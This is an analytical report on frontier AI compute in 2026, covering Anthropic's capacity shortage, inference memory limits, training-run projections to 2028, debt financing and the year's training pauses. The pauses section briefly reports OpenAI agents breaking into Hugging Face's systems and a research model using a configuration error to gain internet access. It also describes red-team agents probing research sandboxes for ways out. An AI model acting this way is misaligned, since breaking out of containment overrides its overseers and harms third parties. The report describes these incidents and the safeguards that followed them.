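In 2026 Anthropic had too little capacity. Axios reported that its paying customers ran into usage limits and outages, and that the company capped use during peak hours. OpenAI responded by saying it would double its own limits, which suggests that the shortage was not equally severe at every company. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that Anthropic almost certainly had much less compute than OpenAI in 2025.

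Usage limits alone are weak evidence of a chip shortage, because a company can also use them to push heavy users towards more expensive plans. Anthropic's spending is better evidence. In the third quarter of 2026, it paid $5.0 billion for compute under short-term commitments, which it said cost significantly more than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts. Anthropic would have had little reason to pay that premium if it had spare chips or could easily have taken some from research.

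Anthropic spent $18.8 billion on compute in the first nine months of the year, including $8.95 billion in the first six, so it spent about $9.9 billion in the third quarter. Short-term compute therefore made up about half of that quarter's compute spending. This expense and a $2.0 billion charge for a donation program turned an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter into a loss of $567 million in the third.

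Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, then fell to about $1.72 in the third. Quarter-over-quarter revenue growth also slowed, from 144% in the second quarter to a still very fast 47% in the third (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

Epoch AI had expected a shortage. In June, *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* predicted that agents with long contexts would be affected most and that access to the best models would become more expensive. It also predicted that everyday users would move to smaller models, which would not necessarily be worse because small models were improving so quickly.

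List prices have not followed that forecast so far. Anthropic cut the price of its top tier from $25 per million input tokens in April to $8 by late 2026. Token prices kept falling, but the shortage led to usage limits and raised Anthropic's costs.

### Why memory and links limit inference

A chip's FLOP/s rating is a poor guide to how many customers it can serve. *Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI inference*, a forum post, gives an example with a model of 1.6 trillion parameters. The model runs on 20 H100s, with each parameter stored in 8 bits:

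1. Producing one token takes about 3.2 trillion operations, which the chips could complete in about 0.05 milliseconds.
2. The chips also have to read all 1.6 terabytes of parameters from memory. At a combined 60 terabytes per second, this takes 27 milliseconds.
3. The arithmetic units therefore work for only about 0.2% of the time.

Serving several hundred requests in one batch solves much of this problem. Training batches contain millions of tokens, so training benefits much more from batching and can reach 30–50% utilization.

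Batching helps much less when requests have long contexts, as they often do when an AI agent works through many files, because the chip has to read a separate record of each context. An H100 takes about 11 milliseconds to read Mistral Large 2's 36-gigabyte record of 100,000 tokens, but less than one millisecond to do the arithmetic for the new token. Each request added to the batch has its own record to read, so the ratio of reading time to arithmetic time hardly improves.

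The records also fill the memory. The table uses chip specifications from SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* and treats all the memory as free for 36-gigabyte records, although in practice parameters take up some of it.

| Chip | Memory | Memory speed | Records that fit | Time to read one record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 2 | 11 milliseconds |
| H200 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | 3 | 7.5 milliseconds |
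| B200 | 180 GB | 8 TB/s | 5 | 4.5 milliseconds |

The H200 has the same peak arithmetic speed as the H100, so it counts as one H100-equivalent. But it can do about 1.4 times as much work on long contexts, because its memory is that much faster.

Links between chips matter because a large model has to run on many chips at once. The links carry about 1 terabyte per second, a third of the speed of an H100's memory, and every exchange adds a fixed delay. Erdil therefore included network speed and delay in his model of inference costs, alongside arithmetic and memory speed. Jung (2025) argues in *Compute Can't Handle the Truth* that communication between GPUs often takes up most of the running time at large scale. Jung works for Panmnesia, which develops chip interconnects, so he has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

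Chip makers have responded to the demand for memory. Memory made up 63% of the component cost of AI chips in early 2026, up from 52% two years earlier, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

### How fast spending and inference capacity are growing

In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic's compute spending was growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of close to $40 billion. That is growth of about 4.2 times a year from mid-2023 to the middle of that quarter, consistent with Epoch AI's estimate.

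Anthropic's compute spending grew even faster in the latest year, reaching 4.8 times its level a year earlier in the third quarter of 2026. Some of the increase went to higher prices for short-term capacity, so its computing power may have grown less than its spending.

OpenAI's R&D share of compute spending is harder to check because the company doesn't publish its accounts. It has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. If that is three times its 2025 spending, the 2025 total was about $17 billion, and the $9 billion projected for R&D was a little over half. Most of the rest would have gone to serving customers. This estimate combines a commitment, a trend and a projection, so the true share could be very different.

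Epoch AI built an Inference Performance Index, which rates chips on memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s, and combined it with chip sales data to estimate growth in the capacity to run agents. That capacity grew 4.6-fold over a year, while computing capacity in 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. The chips could therefore run about 1.8 times as many agents per unit of 8-bit computing capacity as a year before.

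For a developer whose chips follow the same trend, this eases the competition for chips between serving customers and training. If its customers need 4.6 times as much agent work as last year, it can serve them with the same share of its chips. But Anthropic's revenue grew about 12-fold in the year to the third quarter of 2026. If agent work grew as fast as revenue, serving would have needed 2.7 times as large a share of a typical fleet, before any savings from better software or more efficient models.

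Those savings can be large. In October, Epoch AI estimated that the AI chips shipped through 2027 would have enough memory to run between 33 million and 171 million agents at once if all the agents used frontier models, or billions if they used efficient open models. A model's design can thus change the number of agents a chip supports by far more than a year of hardware progress does.

### Which chips can switch between training and serving

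Anthropic describes its compute as a "single, shared resource across all workloads" and assigns capacity to whatever use it considers most productive. In practice, chips are only partly interchangeable, and it is easier to use a training cluster for serving than the reverse.

A provider can serve customers from many separate copies of a model, each running on one server or rack. The copies don't have to communicate, so they can be in different cities. A large pre-training run needs tens of thousands of chips that exchange results every few seconds, usually at one site and for months. Chips spread across many small sites are hard to use for such a run, even if their combined FLOP/s would be sufficient.

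Training also needs more memory for the model itself than serving does. With the usual methods, a developer stores about 16 bytes per parameter during training, because training requires records of how each parameter has been changing. For serving, one byte per parameter is often enough. At those rates, a model with a trillion parameters needs about 16 terabytes for training and 1 terabyte for serving.

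Anthropic uses Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs, and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD, which also makes it harder to move capacity between training and serving customers. Each type needs its own software, and a training run normally uses only one type. Spare Trainium chips would therefore be little help to a training run on TPUs, though Anthropic could use them to serve more customers. It has not disclosed how much capacity it has of each type or how it divides that capacity between training and serving.

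Reinforcement learning makes chips easier to share between training and serving customers. Epoch AI calls running the model in training environments a crucial part of post-training, and this step is inference. In Khatri and colleagues' training method, one round produces up to 11 million tokens. Even at 8 bytes per token, to cover the text and the model's probabilities, the generating chips would send back less than 100 megabytes per round.

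The chips that generate attempts at problems need updated parameters from time to time. An update for a model with a trillion parameters at 8 bits each is 1 terabyte, which takes 20 seconds to send over a link of 400 gigabits per second. Since a single attempt can take several minutes, a developer could generate attempts on serving hardware far from the main cluster. Only the chips that learn from the attempts have to be tightly connected.

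A developer can also generate training attempts on serving chips when customers are less active. If demand averages 60% of its peak, a fleet large enough for the peak has 40% of its chip-hours free. Generation suits these hours because it can stop after any attempt with little loss, whereas pre-training can't make good use of chips that must return to serving customers every morning. According to Axios' source, Anthropic already schedules training around peak hours to reduce costs.

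Reinforcement learning uses inference to generate training data, so what developers spend on serving customers understates how much of their compute goes to inference. Suppose half of the $5.93 billion that Anthropic spent on R&D and internal use went to reinforcement learning, and generation took 50% to 63% of that, in line with Erdil's figures for chip efficiency. Generation would then have cost $1.5 billion to $1.9 billion. Adding the upper estimate of $3.0 billion for serving paying and free users, at least half of Anthropic's compute spending would have gone to running models. The share assumed for reinforcement learning is only an illustration, but chips designed for inference are clearly useful for training too.

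### The dispute over the inference cost burden

Toby Ord and Epoch AI disagree about how long inference will remain a burden. Ord expects most future gains to come from longer reasoning, which takes more compute every time a model is used. If he is right, serving customers will take more and more chips.

Epoch AI replied that the burden from any one improvement fades quickly, because it estimates that costs fall 5- to 10-fold a year. At that rate, the cost of an ability that needs ten times as much inference when it first appears would fall to the old price in 12 to 17 months, and one that needs 100 times as much would take 24 to 34 months. For individual milestones, Epoch AI has found declines of 9- to 900-fold a year. At the fastest of those rates, a tenfold increase would disappear in about four months.

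Anthropic's recent models fit this pattern, by the company's own account. It said that Opus 5.5 costs about 40% less per task than Opus 5, and that Fable 5.1 costs about 25% less than Fable 5 on typical workloads. It attributed both reductions to lower prices and greater efficiency and said that it had preserved its margins, which implies that its own costs fell too.

Falling costs don't fully answer Ord, because customers and developers keep moving to harder tasks. The newest abilities still need a lot of inference, even as last year's become cheap. The burden grows only if the inference needed for the newest tasks grows faster than costs fall. Threefold growth a year would shrink the burden if costs fell fivefold, but 20-fold growth would increase it even at Epoch AI's faster rate of decline. Neither side has a reliable measurement of that growth.

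Chip performance per dollar grows only about 1.5 times a year, so a five- to tenfold annual decline in the cost of inference depends mostly on better software and more efficient models. Developers often make models more efficient by overtraining or distilling them, which lowers the cost of inference but takes more training compute.

The share of compute that Anthropic used for customers fell from at most 44% to at most 27% in a year. This is some evidence that inference is not yet crowding out training. But Anthropic was limiting how much its customers could use, so the figures measure how much compute it gave them rather than how much they wanted. The large purchase of short-term compute in the third quarter suggests that the customer share may have risen again.

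Lower costs may not free many chips for training either. Rao said that after Anthropic cut a price, use rose far more than the cut would justify, according to Podcast Digest. If each task takes half the compute but customers ask for three times as many tasks, serving them takes 50% more compute.

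## How large training runs could become by 2028

If GPT-6 Astra's pre-training took about 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the largest training run of September 2028 would use between 4 × 10²⁷ and 1.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP, depending on how fast runs grow. Judging by the capacity that developers have announced, it would use roughly 10²⁸ FLOP, about 500 times GPT-4's training compute. The main uncertainty is Astra's training compute, which OpenAI has not disclosed.

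Lenders and investors seem willing to pay for this capacity. But after 2027, growth at the recent pace would soon require AI investment to more than double every year. OpenAI and Anthropic paused or delayed training in 2026 for safety reasons, but too briefly to change the projections much.

### Capacity, share and length

The compute in a training run depends on the developer's total computing capacity, the share of it that the run gets, and the length of the run. If utilization stays the same, the growth rates multiply:

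growth in the run = growth in capacity × growth in share × growth in length

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity rose from 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million at the end of 2025, or about fourfold a year. If capacity keeps growing at that rate, training runs can grow fivefold a year only if the share of capacity they use or the time they take rises by 25% a year. If capacity grows only 2.5-fold a year, as the computing power of newly sold AI chips does, that share or time has to double every year.

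The current share can be estimated roughly from Astra, whose 100,000 GPUs were equivalent to about 15% of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025. If capacity kept growing fourfold a year, it doubled by mid-2026, and the share fell to about 7%. The table starts from 10% and shows how long a developer could sustain fivefold growth by raising the share alone.

| Growth in capacity per year | Growth in share needed per year | Share reaches 50% after | Share reaches 100% after |
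|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 1.25-fold | 7.2 years | 10.3 years |
| 3-fold | 1.67-fold | 3.2 years | 4.5 years |
| 2.5-fold | 2-fold | 2.3 years | 3.3 years |

No developer could use all of its chips for one training run. OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between R&D and inference, according to Epoch AI, and experiments take up much of the R&D half. Even 50% is therefore a high estimate of the share of a developer's compute that one run could use.

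Longer runs also leave some room for growth. If Astra's pre-training lasted 90 days, OpenAI could triple the length before reaching nine months, beyond which longer runs stop being worthwhile. Tripling the length and raising the share from 10% to 50% would together multiply compute by 15. If capacity grew only 2.5-fold a year, fivefold growth would require these two changes to supply another doubling each year. They could do so for almost four years after Astra's release, until about mid-2030.

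OpenAI, by contrast, seems to have recently used a shrinking share of its chips for its largest training run. By the central estimate, its training compute grew about 2.7-fold a year from GPT-4 to Astra, more slowly than its capacity grew in 2024 and 2025. OpenAI could reverse this, but it may prefer to use new chips for experiments and customers.

### Projections for September 2028

OpenAI released Astra in September 2026, so a projection to September 2028 covers two years. Over that time, compute would grow 6.25-fold at a rate of 2.5 times a year, 16-fold at 4 times a year, and 25-fold at 5 times a year. The table applies these rates to several of the possible figures for Astra.

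| Astra's pre-training compute (FLOP) | 2.5× a year | 4× a year | 5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 × 10²⁶ (30 days, 16-bit) | 1.0 × 10²⁷ | 2.6 × 10²⁷ | 4.0 × 10²⁷ |
| 6.8 × 10²⁶ (90 days, 16-bit) | 4.3 × 10²⁷ | 1.1 × 10²⁸ | 1.7 × 10²⁸ |
| 1.4 × 10²⁷ (90 days, 8-bit) | 8.8 × 10²⁷ | 2.2 × 10²⁸ | 3.5 × 10²⁸ |
| 2.6 × 10²⁷ (150 days, 8-bit) | 1.6 × 10²⁸ | 4.2 × 10²⁸ | 6.5 × 10²⁸ |

The choice of growth rate changes the forecast by a factor of four, while the estimates for Astra differ by a factor of 16. Learning the length of Astra's run and its arithmetic precision from OpenAI would therefore narrow the forecast more than learning the growth rate for the next two years.

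The top row probably doesn't describe the industry's largest run, because xAI seems to have used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 4 in 2025. Starting from that figure gives 3 × 10²⁷ to 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP for 2028. The bottom row may exaggerate future growth, because a 150-day run would reach nine months before it doubled in length, and a developer that already trains in 8-bit arithmetic can't gain from switching to it.

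Fivefold growth would also mean a return to the pace before Grok 3, because the largest known runs have grown more slowly since then.

### Comparison with announced capacity

PC Gamer reported that after Astra's release, Jensen Huang of Nvidia wrote that another 400,000 GPUs would come online next. According to 박 (2026), in *젠슨 황 "GPU 40만개 추가 가동"…AI 인프라 더 커진다*, he did not say when this would happen or what the GPUs would be used for. They could serve customers or run experiments rather than train one model.

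Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites an internal OpenAI forecast that the company's data centers would reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. If that means 12 GW at the end of 2027, power would grow 2.5-fold a year. From 2023 to 2025, OpenAI's computing capacity per watt rose by about a third each year. If that continued, its total computing capacity would grow about 3.4-fold a year, to roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027.

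The next table compares both figures with the central projections, assuming that Astra's pre-training took 90 days and that future runs use the same arithmetic at the same utilization.

| Growth in the largest run per year | Days needed on 400,000 Grace Blackwell GPUs | H100-equivalents needed for a 90-day run | Share of OpenAI's forecast capacity, 90-day run | Share of OpenAI's forecast capacity, nine-month run |
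|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5× | 140 | 1.6 million | 8% | 3% |
| 4× | 360 | 4.0 million | 20% | 7% |
| 5× | 560 | 6.3 million | 31% | 10% |

The 400,000 GPUs would be enough for growth of 2.5 times a year. Growth of 4 times a year would take nearly a year of training, which is longer than ideal but possible. Growth of 5 times a year would take a year and a half, twice the useful length of a run, so OpenAI would need more chips or faster ones.

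OpenAI's forecast capacity would be enough for any of the three rates. If its largest run kept using the same share of capacity for the same length of time, and capacity grew 3.4 times a year, the run would reach about 8 × 10²⁷ FLOP by September 2028. A run a third longer would reach 10²⁸ FLOP.

Getting enough chips to work together may be harder than acquiring them. The largest site expected by January 2028, Meta's Hyperion, would have 3.7 million H100-equivalents. A 90-day run on the fivefold path would need 6.3 million, so a developer would have to link several sites or train for longer.

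The forecast is also an internal OpenAI plan, and construction delays are common. In May 2026, Epoch AI cited outside analysts who expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5 to 6 GW each by the end of that year. If OpenAI does, it would need to increase its power 2- to 2.4-fold in 2027 to reach 12 GW by the end of that year. With the same gain in efficiency, its computing capacity would grow 2.7- to 3.2-fold in 2027, less than the fourfold growth of 2024 and 2025.

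### Developers' shares of world compute

A developer's compute can grow faster than the world's supply of chips only if the developer takes a larger share of that supply. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most compute still had less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025. The shares in this table assume that about 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90% interval | Share of world total |
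|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

The world total is also uncertain. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by then, and Epoch AI assumes that chips start running one quarter after they are sold. If they took two quarters, only 12 million would have been running, and the five developers would have had about half of them.

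The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. The computing power sold each quarter is growing more slowly, at 2.5-fold a year according to Epoch AI. If sales keep growing at that rate, the stock will eventually grow at the same rate, so world capacity will probably grow between 2.5- and 3-fold a year.

If OpenAI's computing capacity keeps quadrupling each year from the end of 2025 and the world's AI computing capacity triples each year, OpenAI will have 24% of the world total by September 2028. If the world total grows only 2.5-fold a year, OpenAI will have 40%. One company might reach a share that large. But if Anthropic grew equally fast, the two together would have 40% to 67%, leaving much less for Google, Meta, smaller developers and other uses of AI chips.

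Developers can also rent computing capacity from each other. Anthropic rented all of SpaceXAI's Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. Between May and October 2026, it signed agreements with SpaceX worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* (2026). Such deals let a leading developer enlarge its training runs without any increase in world chip production, but they leave the chips' owner with fewer for its own models.

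The largest run of 2028 could also come from Google. At the end of 2025 it owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute, including roughly 4 million H100-equivalents in operation, as many as a 90-day run on the fourfold path would need in 2028. But Google's chips are spread over many sites, and it would have to move a lot of capacity from other work, since about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business.

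### How developers finance the capacity

The leading developers can't pay for all this capacity from current income, so they also borrow against future income. Anthropic, for example, announced plans in November 2025 to invest $50 billion in US computing infrastructure, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Epoch AI has since identified nearly $50 billion of debt connected with those plans. Lenders agreed to much of it in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue surged.

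Most of the debt, $34.5 billion, is for more than 1 GW of Google's TPU systems. The arrangement works as follows:

1. Anthropic commits to leasing the systems for five years.
2. A company created for this deal borrows the money, buys the systems and leases them to Anthropic.
3. Lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives, so the debt stays roughly in line with the equipment that secures it.
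4. Anthropic's lease payments cover the interest and repay the debt.
5. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the equipment sold. It must then cover most of what the protected lenders are still owed, up to about $29 billion.

Broadcom accepts this risk because it profits from TPU sales. Its guarantee covers $30 billion of the debt.

| Part of the debt | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom guarantee |
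|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury yields | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

At the B rate, the A2 debt would cost $660 million more in interest each year. Some of that difference is because the A lenders get repaid before the B lenders.

Lenders supplied another $15.2 billion to build five data centers with 1.43 GW of IT power. Fluidstack, a cloud provider, will rent the buildings and supply the capacity to Anthropic. Google will cover part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying. Even with Google's support, the debt for one site, Lake Mariner in New York State, has an interest rate of 7.75%. Epoch AI thinks lenders are charging for the risk of construction delays and the limits on Google's guarantee.

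Together, the deals imply up to about $45 billion of debt per gigawatt. At that rate, expanding OpenAI from 1.9 GW to 12 GW would take about $450 billion of debt. Broadcom and the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone plan to use the TPU arrangement to deploy more than 20 GW through 2028 for Anthropic, OpenAI and others, which would take roughly $900 billion.

Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth in frontier compute. The case study supports that conclusion for the first gigawatt or so, but later deals would be far larger. Lenders accepted only $4.5 billion of the TPU debt without a guarantee. If suppliers had to guarantee 20 GW on the same terms, they could be liable for around $580 billion, though the amount would fall as developers made payments. Suppliers may be unwilling to take on that much risk, or lenders may doubt that the suppliers could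 pay.

Suppliers went much further in their later contracts with Anthropic. The company disclosed in its prospectus that it plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute (Forlini, 2026). According to UA.News, $417 billion of this is for agreements starting in 2026 or 2027. The rest, $125 billion to $150 billion, is for capacity expected between 2028 and 2031, too late for most runs that finish by September 2028.

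Other published totals differ because they count different things. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) compares Reuters' figure of at least $518 billion, from an earlier draft, with MarketWatch's $807 billion, which includes spending that may never happen. Reuters found that Anthropic would have to pay about 80% of its total even if it didn't use the capacity. Such terms help suppliers borrow to build, so the capacity is more likely to exist in 2028 even if demand falls.

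Anthropic itself has supplied very little of the money so far. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). By the end of June it had also signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun.

Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest compute deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the capacity arrives, more than twice the company's annualized revenue in mid-2026. thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put Anthropic's cash at $131 billion, and its share sale in November raised another $81.3 billion. Together, these would pay for about two years of the five deals. The capacity planned for 2027 and 2028 therefore looks affordable, but Anthropic's revenue must keep growing fast to pay for much more after that.

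### Growth after 2027

Once the leading developers can no longer increase their share of the world's chips, their compute can grow only as fast as total chip production. Epoch AI argues that fourfold growth would then require capital spending on AI to more than double every year, even though chips keep getting cheaper. In 2026 that spending was already approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of the world's economic output, and took up most of the big cloud companies' operating profits.

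The required growth in spending is the growth in computing power divided by the growth in performance per dollar. The latest estimate is that performance per dollar grows 1.49-fold a year, so for the computing power sold each year to grow fourfold, spending must grow 4/1.49 = 2.7-fold. The table starts from spending of $1 trillion in 2027.

| Growth in computing power sold per year | Growth in spending per year | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
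|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4× | 2.7× | $2.7 trillion | $7.2 trillion | $19 trillion |
| 2.5× | 1.7× | $1.7 trillion | $2.8 trillion | $4.7 trillion |
| 1.49× | none | $1 trillion | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |

Fourfold annual growth in training compute would require spending more than a sixth of the world's current economic output by 2030. Epoch AI considers that feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth. Growth of 2.5 times a year matches the recent 70% annual rise in the big cloud companies' capital spending, but even that would bring spending to $4.7 trillion by 2030.

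These limits matter more for 2030 than for 2028, because OpenAI and Anthropic can still increase their shares before then. Even with flat spending, the total stock of compute would keep growing, because companies would keep adding chips and each year's chips would be better than the last.

Epoch AI has been more optimistic elsewhere. Its overview of trends, updated in November 2026, says that growth in compute, power and training costs appears "set to continue through 2030". This rests mainly on its 2024 study of physical limits, which found that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be possible by then. If the largest run grew fourfold each year from Astra's central estimate, it would reach 1.7 × 10²⁹ FLOP by September 2030, close to that figure. If it grew 2.5-fold each year, it would reach only 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

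The two positions are compatible, since the 2024 study covered what would be possible and did not address whether anyone would pay for it. If the spending argument is right, runs will fall short of the physical limit unless AI brings in far more revenue than it does now.

Toby Ord argues that further reinforcement learning brings poor returns, which would be another reason to expect slower growth. The growth rates of 2025 suggest that leading developers had used up most of the easy gains by 2026. If so, they would have less reason to enlarge their runs from about 2027, and might use new chips for longer reasoning at inference instead.

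OpenAI pre-trained Astra on 100,000 GPUs, which is some evidence that larger runs still seemed worthwhile in 2026, at least for pre-training. Ord's argument is mainly about reinforcement learning, so Astra doesn't refute it. If he is right, runs would grow more slowly than capacity, and even the projection for 2.5-fold growth could be too high.

### Training pauses in 2026

Developers can also choose to train less than their chips allow. OpenAI did so after July 2026, when its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. It first paused research-cluster work in which frontier models could run code or use tools with internet access, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). It later let some of this work resume under stricter controls.

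In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. The company also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. OpenAI later said it had restarted the large run on August 28. In September, it stressed that the pause "did not halt all research".

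A further pause, covering training and internal use of OpenAI's most capable models, began on September 20 after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments, fixed the weaknesses they found and resumed on October 1, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. The models now train without internet access.

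Anthropic also paused some of its training during the summer. Fortune (2026) quoted Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, who called such slowdowns a good first step but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing" at every leading developer instead of ad hoc decisions.

Anthropic next delayed pre-training itself. On November 30, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had moved pre-training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He said the delay was to improve the model's alignment and protect its parameters from theft, and that no incident had prompted it. Smaller research runs continued, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), and Anthropic said it would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

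| Developer | What stopped | Length | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models intended for release | 2 weeks | Resumed |
| OpenAI | Largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until August 28 | Resumed |
| OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | Resumed October 1 |
| Anthropic | Pre-training of its next model | At least 6 weeks | Due to start in January |

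These delays have little effect on the projections. If runs grow fourfold a year, the largest run finished by a given date uses about 15% less compute with a six-week delay and 4% less with an 11-day delay. A six-month delay would halve the compute, which is still a much smaller effect than the uncertainty about Astra's compute.

A delayed run may end up larger than planned, because the developer keeps receiving chips while it waits. Meanwhile, it can use the chips it has for post-training, research or serving customers. To slow growth for years, a developer would have to cap the compute in its runs or order fewer chips. Neither company has announced such a cap, and both have kept expanding their capacity.

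Safety work can also permanently increase the compute each run needs. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the inference compute it covers. In reinforcement learning, generating attempts takes roughly 50% to 63% of the chips' time, so monitoring every attempt would add 10% to 13% to the run's total compute. On the same chips for the same time, the model would get about a tenth less training. That is a one-time loss, equivalent to less than a month of growth if training compute grows fourfold a year.

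Outsiders can't confirm how much training Anthropic has given up. A commenter on StanislavKrym's (2026) post on the forum LessWrong, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pre-training other models and would use its chips for post-training anyway. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that only Anthropic knows the original start date. But the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk, so some delay probably took place.

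Anthropic also now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop more capable ones. Amodei wants the law to require all leading developers to wait 60 to 90 days, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026). Such a rule would slow research without limiting the size of a run. His outline for legislation also calls for pacing frontier AI development more generally. If Congress turned that into a limit on training compute, the limit could slow compute growth far more than the pauses of 2026 did. In early December, the outline was still only a proposal.
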